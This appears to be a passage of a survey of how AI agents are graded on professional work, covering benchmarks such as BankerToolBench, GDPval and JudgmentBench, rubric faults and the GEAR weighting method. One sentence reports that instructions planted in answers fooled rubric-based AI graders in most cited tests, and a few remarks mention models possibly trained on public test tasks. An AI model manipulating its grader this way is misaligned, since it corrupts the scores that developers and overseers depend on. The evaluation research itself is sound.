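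Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these results. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* page lists a score of 0.761 for MiniMax M3, but it lists no other models, and its grader and benchmark version may differ from the original study's.

### Grading a deck as a managing director would

Across all nine models tested in BankerToolBench, scores averaged 50.7 on marketing material and 44.8 on financial modelling. A slide deck has fewer hidden parts than a spreadsheet, but its quality depends more on the whole, because a client can read twenty correct slides and still not know what the bank recommends.

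*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) evaluates banking presentations with a short rubric that puts much of its weight on such questions. A language model grades each deck in the role of a managing director and is not told who made it.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Consistency, and figures that a reader can verify | 20 |
| Orientation of the reader | 15 |
| A main message that is clear within ten seconds | 15 |
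| A recommendation that says what to do, when and who | 15 |
| Financial depth and scenarios | 15 |
| Slide titles that tell the story in order | 10 |
| Reasons to choose this bank | 5 |
| Visual quality and usefulness in a meeting | 5 |

These criteria get graded scores because a storyline, unlike a balance sheet, can be partly good. To limit the judge's discretion, the instructions require it to give exact quotations with page numbers and redo whatever arithmetic it can.

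The judge also decides whether it would send the deck as it is, after corrections or not at all. It can't choose "as it is", whatever the total score, if two pages contradict each other, the pages don't support a figure, the wording sounds machine-written or the layout has a visible mistake. The pitch deck with two different revenues could therefore score 90 and still not be ready to send. BankerToolBench has no such rule for its main score, so ten points for minor merits can make up for failing one critical criterion.

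The judge receives rendered images of four slides at a time, along with the extracted text. This lets it detect a crowded page or a missing recommendation, but not whether a chart is linked to its data, which a colleague would find out when updating the deck.

### APEX-Agents: banking, consulting and law

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The benchmark comes from Mercor, a company that hires experts to create tasks for AI developers. Agents work with files and several applications, as in BankerToolBench, but the tasks are shorter. Lau and colleagues put the banking tasks at 1.4 hours on average, with typically fewer than three criteria, and found that only 17% require a file as output. The other banking tasks therefore test whether an agent can find and calculate something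 in a realistic workplace, more than whether it can produce a finished document.

The main score, Pass@1, is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly on its first attempt. A merger model with eight results to fill in, for example, passes only if all eight are right, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. A second score, the mean score, gives partial credit. An agent that got five of the eight results right would score 0 on Pass@1 and, if the criteria have equal weight, 0.63 on the mean score.

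In January 2026, the best of eight agents, based on Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. The margins of error are more than four points, so the order of the two Claude models is uncertain. The January and current scores may not be fully comparable, because by September Mercor was reporting on a version 1.1.

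Version 1.1 also tests whether an agent looks for information that the task leaves out, for example in colleagues' messages. Mercor (2026) found that the same model sometimes searched the messages in one run but not in another. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93.1% of its runs. Claude models searched slightly less often but were generally better at turning what they found into a correct result. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts.

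The results for single professions depend on the setup. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports top scores of 67.3% in consulting, by GPT-6 Astra, and 55.7% in banking, by Claude Fable 5.1. But in Mercor's "Loop" ranking for banking, Gemini 3.7 Flash leads with 71.3%. The two top banking scores differ by more than 15 points, which is more than most of the gaps between leading models.

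The bankers' complaints about BankerToolBench may still hold despite the high scores on APEX-Agents, because an all-or-nothing score depends heavily on the number of criteria. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it meets every criterion in 73% of tasks with three criteria and in almost none with 150. In the "Loop" ranking, Gemini 3.7 Flash's mean score of 77.1% is only about six points above its Pass@1, which fits a test with few criteria per task.

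### BigFinanceBench: grading the derivation

Some financial work ends in a single number, and its value depends on whether a colleague can check how that number was derived. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the whole derivation. It has 928 research questions and 15,656 criteria, about 17 per question. Most of its 52 authors are current or former investment bankers and private equity investors, and a separate panel of 12 experts reviewed their work.

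The agent searches the web and company filings, runs calculations in Python and submits a short answer. Two language models then grade its visible steps and its answer against every criterion. The agent doesn't have to produce a spreadsheet or a report, so the benchmark tests an analyst's reasoning and sources but not file layout.

One question concerns the business division of Udemy, which sells online courses. It asks how fast annual recurring revenue would grow if existing customers as a group came to spend 97% of what they spent a year earlier, the current rate for large customers, and new customers added $25 million. The calculation has four steps:

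- 527.20 million × 0.97 = 511.38 million from existing customers
- 511.38 + 25 = 536.38 million in total
- 536.38 − 527.20 = 9.18 million of growth
- 9.18 / 527.20 = 1.74%

The nine criteria are worth 30 points in total, including 10 for the final percentage. An agent that makes a mistake only in the last division earns 20 points, or 0.67. One that looks up the wrong retention rate but otherwise calculates correctly earns 6 points, or 0.20, because the error changes every later figure. A check of the final answer alone would give both agents 0. The rubric distinguishes between them, but it penalizes the retention-rate error five times. The Universal Verifier is designed to avoid such repeated penalties.

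Authors and reviewers kept questions that required difficult reasoning and rejected those that only required many simple lookups. Calculation accounts for 63.2% of the points and retrieval for 29.5%.

The best of ten models earned 58.8% of the points. Wang and colleagues tried their questions on leading models and recorded how these failed, so the score reflects performance on difficult questions rather than on an analyst's normal workload. They also found that the final answer is a useful but imperfect guide to the quality of the derivation.

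### PaperBench: criteria in a tree

PaperBench, published in 2025 by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, tests whether an agent given one of 20 machine-learning papers can write code that reproduces its results. The team worked with the papers' authors to develop 8,316 requirements. Each paper's requirements are arranged as a tree, because a flat list of hundreds would be hard to weight. The top of the tree stands for the whole replication, its branches for large parts such as a single experiment, and its leaves for requirements that a judge can mark as met or unmet.

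A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every requirement above it gets the weighted mean of its children:

score of parent = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of child j and sⱼ its score. Suppose one experiment has three children.

| Requirement | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code implements the new method | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The code prepares the data as described | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The results match those in the paper | 2 | 0 | 0 |
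| **Experiment** | **6** | **0.42** | **2.5** |

The experiment scores 2.5/6, or about 0.42, which then counts as one child's score at the next level up. The 0.5 in the first row could come from two equally weighted leaves, one of them met. Each leaf would then determine 3/6 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the experiment's score.

The first requirement would still determine half of the experiment's score if it were divided into ten leaves instead of two. But in a flat list, every added criterion increases the weight of its subject, which is how one legal argument in PRBench came to be worth 24 points. Whoever writes a tree has to choose sensible weights at every level, and a leaf several levels down may hardly affect the total even if the replication depends on it.

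The best agent in the original test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by doctoral-level researchers reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. These scores date from early 2025 and the models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can replicate now.

### GDPval: experts compare whole deliverables

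GDPval, published by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including nursing, mechanical engineering and social work, which the benchmarks for written advice hardly cover. An expert in the occupation compares a model's deliverable with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and judges which is better. The score is the share of comparisons that the model's work wins or ties.

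This method can account for qualities that are missing from a rubric. An expert may prefer a report because it leads with the point the client cares about, or reject one because a chart is misleading in a way that no one foresaw. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own criteria, saying that even a deliverable that scores above 95 can be unfit for a client. An employer can also use a win rate against professionals to see how the work compares with a professional's, which isn't possible with a rubric score of 60% alone.

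But an expert who compares two files as a whole can overlook something important. In a separate study for BankerToolBench, bankers chose between two agents' deliverables, and many later admitted they had forgotten to check whether the key spreadsheet values were formulas. Experts also disagree about which deliverable is better. On a set of GDPval tasks, they agreed only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

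A rubric can show what went wrong. Rubric criteria revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 types in values where formulas belong, which a developer could not have learned from a preference for one workbook over another. Once the rubric exists, grading more work is also cheap. Gandalf, the automatic grader for BankerToolBench, costs about 50 cents per task, although some of its verdicts are wrong. An expert would have to spend time on each new deliverable.

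Low cost also allows developers to use the scores as rewards in training, which needs far more attempts at every task than experts could compare by hand. Lau and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, on 80 of the tasks, with the rubric score as the only training signal. On the other 20 tasks, the smaller model's average score rose from 0.01 to 0.13 and the larger one's from 0.03 to 0.14. The experiment shows that agents can learn from such rewards, but it doesn't show that the rewards produce usable work, because the trained models still failed most of the criteria.

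Mercor has extended GDPval with private tasks. The next table gives Mercor's scores for five models on the public and private tasks. The original study reported win rates against professionals, but Mercor's scores on the public tasks may use a different measure.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
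| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models score lower on the private tasks, which could be harder. But Fable 5 ranks last on the public tasks and first on the private ones, and greater difficulty doesn't explain this as easily. Some models may have learned from the public tasks or very similar material.

### Coverage of finished work

The next table compares the benchmarks. Task length is the time a human professional would take. The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the professions by difficulty.

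| Benchmark | Profession | Task length | Deliverable | Grader | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | investment banking | 5 hours | spreadsheets, decks, PDFs | agent that opens the files | 58.1% (April 2026), 76.1% listed since |
| APEX-Agents | investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 1.4 hours (banking) | mostly answers, some files | model that reads the answer and text from files | 82.4% (autumn 2026) |
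| BigFinanceBench | financial research | – | short answer with visible steps | two models that read the steps | 58.8% (June 2026) |
| PaperBench | machine-learning research | more than 48 hours | working code | model with a tree of criteria | 21.0% (2025) |
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 7 hours (finance) | documents and other files | experts who compare pairs | 86.0% (public tasks, Mercor's score) |

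Models score much lower on a newer test. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which covers eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and hardware. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored 0 in finance and law, according to Under30CEO. In one finance task, a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files. SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for putting all the necessary details in the prompt. The contrast with APEX-Agents suggests that the amount of searching and the length of the work affect scores at least as much as the profession does.

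The four rubric-based benchmarks in the table concentrate on finance, consulting, corporate law and machine learning. None requires an engineering drawing, a lesson plan or a patient's care plan. BankerToolBench focuses on the United States and leaves out confidential deal documents. Its tasks end when the agent hands in its work, whereas a junior banker would get comments from several colleagues, revise the files and perhaps learn halfway through that the client has changed the terms.

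## Do rubric scores agree with expert judgement?

Suppose two junior lawyers each write a memo on whether a client can still sue a supplier, and a grader scores both on ten equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct deadline for suing | met | unmet |
| Explains how it calculated the deadline | met | met |
| Recommends filing two weeks before the deadline | met | met |
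| Uses the firm's standard heading | unmet | met |
| Six other criteria | met | met |
| **Rubric score** | **0.9** | **0.9** |

A partner could add the heading to memo A and send it, but a client who relied on memo B might sue too late and lose the claim. Even so, every verdict the judge gave in the table is correct.

Rubric scores therefore agree with expert judgement only if the judge applies each criterion as an expert would, the criteria cover what experts care about, and the total ranks the work as experts would. The agreement figures for HealthBench and the bankers' files cover only verdicts on individual criteria.

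### Verdicts on single criteria

Average agreement can hide poor performance on difficult cases, because many verdicts are easy. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, collected 3,486 harder ones from tests of instruction following. Each consists of an instruction, a model's answer and one criterion that people had written or checked. The team selected and labelled them in three steps:

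1. Four language models judged each answer against its full list of criteria. The team dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same models judged each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, it went into the "Easy" set.
3. Two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments on the criteria still in dispute. If these two agreed, the criterion went into the "Hard" set, and otherwise the team dropped it.

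The next table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than guessing on the Hard set. The lead held by o3 is weaker evidence of accuracy because o3 helped set the labels. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85.0% of a sample of 160 criteria from both sets, so the test may not be able to measure accuracy much above 85%. These judges would do better on ordinary rubrics, which include the easy criteria the team dropped.

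ProfBench also uses its experts' verdicts on answers from three models to measure whether a judge favours certain providers. This matters because favouritism does not cancel out over many answers, as random mistakes partly do. Suppose the experts mark 60% of the criteria as met for each of two models, while a judge marks 65% as met for one and 57% for the other. The judge has created an eight-point gap between models the experts scored equally. A judge that scored both models five points too high would be further off on average but would still rank them as equal.

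Instructions planted in an answer can also manipulate the judge. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites tests in which 56.9% of such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded.

### Faulty criteria

A perfect judge can't make up for bad criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) lets researchers compare model-written criteria with human ones on 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen so that surface features such as length and formatting make the worse answer look better. Experts wrote yes/no criteria for each pair from the instruction alone, so they could not tailor the criteria to an answer they liked.

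The evidence is mixed on whether people or models write better criteria. In PanCanBench, GPT-5's criteria were easier to meet than those of the oncology fellows. But *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on research questions, rubrics created automatically by its own method won 70% of their matches against other rubrics, while human-written ones won 28%.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine classes, in a scheme called RIFT. The examples here are invented and use the earlier question about a cold.

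| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "Gives good advice" |
| No basis for checking | "Follows current guidelines", without naming any |
| Several requirements in one | "Recommends rest, fluids and a painkiller" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about symptoms that call for a doctor |
| Off the subject | "Explains how viruses multiply" |
| Too rigid | "Recommends chicken soup", when any warm drink would do |
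| Duplicate | "Recommends rest" and "tells the user to take it easy" |
| Easy to game | "Mentions at least ten symptoms" |
| Wrong weights | 5 points for a friendly greeting, 1 for a safe dose |

To test whether software can detect these faults, the team took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and had a language model introduce known faults, producing 720 faulty versions. For each version they calculated 17 measures, such as the number of criteria and how relevant each is to the task. A simple classifier using these measures correctly identified which of eight faults a version had in 75.0% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and the rubric, named the right fault or correctly found none in 56.7% of cases. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

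The comparison favours the classifier because it used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original. A developer with a single new rubric has no clean original to compare it with.

Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics give more weight to less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential, by playing a panel of five experts that included a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. The result therefore shows that the human experts and the model disagree about priorities, and the human experts may be right.

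### JudgmentBench: lawyers rank legal documents

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether rubric totals rank legal work correctly. It compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, in which a lawyer reads two documents and picks the better one. The 30 tasks come from a private benchmark owned by the legal-software company Harvey. One task is to prepare questions for a first interview with a client, and another is to find the clauses in a contract that a takeover would trigger. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

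To compare the two methods fairly, the team needed a ranking that came from neither. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels, prompting it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. They treated the requested order as the true ranking. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences between the documents realistic. As a further check, GPT-5.4 compared documents from neighbouring levels and preferred the higher one slightly more than two thirds of the time.

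The raters were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements, and each lawyer used only one method per task.

| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all judgements on a task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single comparisons in which the higher level won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
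| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

With three levels and no ties, the rank correlation for a task is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two adjacent levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders would average 0, so the rubric totals did only slightly better than chance.

The gap in the first row is much larger than in the second because pooling pairwise judgements corrects individual mistakes. Each pair of levels in a task had about 17 judgements. If each is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric much less: average scores put only 57% of the pairs in the intended order. More raters can't correct the order if the criteria don't reward what separates the documents.

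The scores on individual criteria support this explanation. When the team compared excellent with intermediate documents on the same criterion, both received the same score in 75.4% of cases. The excellent document scored higher in 14.1% and lower in 10.5%.

With GPT-5.4 as judge, better documents also lost more points for faults, which roughly cancelled the extra points they earned for merits. From the lowest level to the highest, documents earned an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for merits and lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 for faults, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent documents scored higher than intermediate ones from 37% to 83%, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

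### How much of the lawyers' preference was for length?

In 99.3% of the original pairs, the higher-level document was also the longer one. A lawyer who always picked the longer document would therefore have scored higher than everyone in the study. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to make it the longer one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. The share who preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

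If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half of this drop, or 13.3 points. That is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, though the share not linked to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. With length balanced, the excellent document would win 57.0% of the time, not far above the rubric's 54.2%, although the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. Some of the extra length may have been useful analysis, and rewriting a document to reach a word count may change its quality in other ways.

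The intended order is open to doubt. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience preferred the higher level in 55.7% of their pairwise judgements, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The most senior lawyers may have been worse at recognizing quality, or they may have disagreed with the prompts' criteria for a good document.

*SoK* adds that JudgmentBench raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect that difference. Yang and colleagues also tested mixed profiles, such as deep but imprecise documents, and pairwise comparison still did better, by 58% to 45%, though GPT-5.4 was the only judge in that test. The study is good evidence that these rubrics missed the differences between these documents, but much weaker evidence that pairwise comparison measures legal quality better in general.

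### A rubric tested against sales

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with real sales rather than a constructed ranking. The sales come from a Chinese matchmaking company that sells subscriptions to parents seeking a partner for their adult child. The team selected 60 conversations between parents and human consultants, 25 of which had led to a payment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, and the team calculated how closely the scores were associated with payment.

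| Score | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing (knowing when to press on and when to wait) | 0.354 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.018 |
| Total, with the company's existing weights | 0.272 |
| Total, with pacing at 40% and memory at 0 | 0.351 |

The total score followed sales less closely than either of its two best dimensions because it also included dimensions with little connection to sales. Changing the weights helped, but the new total still didn't beat the best single dimension. The team did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, which is quite possible with 60 conversations. The new weights came from a pilot with only 14 conversations, so another company would have to find and test its own.

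A sale is also a different standard from expert judgement. A consultant who pressures a worried parent into paying for a year might score well on this measure, although a careful reviewer would call the conversation bad. If the transcripts showed customers agreeing to pay, that outcome may have led the judge to rate the pacing higher.

### How correct verdicts add up to a misleading total

The two memos show several ways this can happen. If the rubric had no criterion for the deadline, memo B would score 9/9, or 1.0, and memo A would score 8/9, or 0.89. The unusable memo would then rank first even if the judge graded every criterion correctly.

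The weights can have almost as much influence. If the deadline were worth 5 points instead of 1, memo A would score 13/14, or 0.93, and memo B 9/14, or 0.64. Experts usually set weights by intuition. Aich and colleagues propose checking them by calculating the highest score an answer can get while failing one essential criterion. For the original memo rubric this is 0.9, which is a sign that the deadline has too little weight.

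Another problem is that criteria depend on one another. Memo B earned points for explaining its calculation and recommending a filing date, but both are worthless if the deadline is wrong. The survey by Chen and colleagues defines a rubric's criteria as mutually independent, but real rubrics often don't fit this definition. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search HealthBench's rubrics for dependencies and found at least one in 91.8% of them.

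Finally, the total score may be too coarse to separate good answers. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the RIFT scheme to medical benchmarks, lists this as a separate fault called "low signal". *Rubricon* (2026) reports results on RubricBench, where one answer in each pair is better than the other. With rubrics from six automatic methods, the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10 in only 46% to 62% of comparisons. The highest share came from the method with the shortest rubrics, which averaged about seven criteria. This is partly because, with equal weights, one verdict changes the score by 0.14 on a rubric with seven criteria but by only 0.05 on one with twenty. A short rubric therefore spreads the scores more, but it also gives a wrong verdict more influence.

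### Mandatory criteria and dependent scores

The simplest remedy for memo B is to make a correct deadline mandatory, so that any memo that gets it wrong fails. Under such a rule, nearly all of GPT-5.4's deliverables on BankerToolBench would have failed.

Under this rule, as with a veto in a training reward, a single mistake by the judge can change the overall result. If a rubric has five mandatory criteria and the judge wrongly fails each of them 5% of the time, independently, about 23% of flawless memos will fail. Rechecking every failed mandatory criterion would reduce this number but take more of the judge's or an expert's time.

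Lv and colleagues propose a milder rule called GEAR, which reduces the credit for a criterion when something it depends on has failed:

q = p · Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) · λⱼ)

p is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer meets the criterion, and q is that estimate after adjustment. For each prerequisite j, qⱼ is the prerequisite's own adjusted estimate and λⱼ is the share of credit that remains if that prerequisite fails. The team sets λ at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. The score is the usual weighted sum, with q in place of the verdict.

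If the correct deadline is a strong prerequisite for the calculation and the filing date, memo B earns 0.2 points instead of 1 for each of those two criteria. Its score falls from 0.9 to 0.74, while memo A stays at 0.9. If the judge puts the chance that the deadline is right at 50%, each dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). GEAR ranks the memos correctly, but someone who sees only the 0.74 might still consider memo B usable.

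Lv and colleagues trained two small models with three kinds of reward and tested them on health advice, writing and Chinese legal cases. The next table gives the average scores. "All or nothing" means a criterion gets no credit if its prerequisite fails.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| All or nothing | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The all-or-nothing rule did worse than the plain sum, probably because the judge's mistakes removed deserved credit. This result is a reason for caution about strict rules in training, though the comparison didn't directly test a rule that fails the whole answer.

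GEAR's gains remained when other judges scored the answers, and people preferred answers from training with GEAR to those from training with the plain sum in 72.9% of comparisons that weren't ties. They rated how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether a doctor or lawyer would consider them correct. The experiment therefore shows that GEAR is a better training reward than the plain sum, but not that its scores rank existing work as experts would.

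Applying the formula takes about four milliseconds per answer, but the dependencies in each rubric have to be identified first. Two annotators checked 180 of the dependencies the program had found and accepted 91.7%, but they did not look for any it had missed. It takes less work to write the condition into the criterion, as in "recommends filing two weeks before the correct deadline". In a separate test, this achieved slightly more than half of GEAR's improvement. Neither method helps if the rubric has no criterion for the deadline.

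### Comparing answers with a rubric

Pairwise comparison avoids adding up points, and GDPval already uses it with human experts. A hybrid method gives the judge a rubric and asks which of two answers is better. When comparing the memos, the judge could treat the wrong deadline as more serious than the missing heading, even though both criteria have the same weight.

*SoK* reports that on American law exams, a pairwise judge with the rubric did about as well as ordinary rubric scoring. Elsewhere, ranking essays in pairs worked better than scoring them separately and was harder to manipulate with phrases designed to fool a judge. But pairwise judges share the usual bias towards longer answers, and the order of the two answers may also influence them.

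The *Open Rubric System* (2026), a hybrid designed for training, therefore judges each benchmark pair in both orders, as RAVEN-Eval does, and declares a tie if the verdicts differ. For 16 answers to one question, comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 assessments, while scoring each answer separately takes 16. A developer can reduce the number of comparisons by comparing each answer with only a few others, but the ranking then becomes less certain.

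A comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to use. If both memos gave the wrong deadline, one would still win. A judge could expose such a fault by comparing the two answers on each criterion and giving a reason each time, but *SoK* notes that nobody has yet tested this approach.
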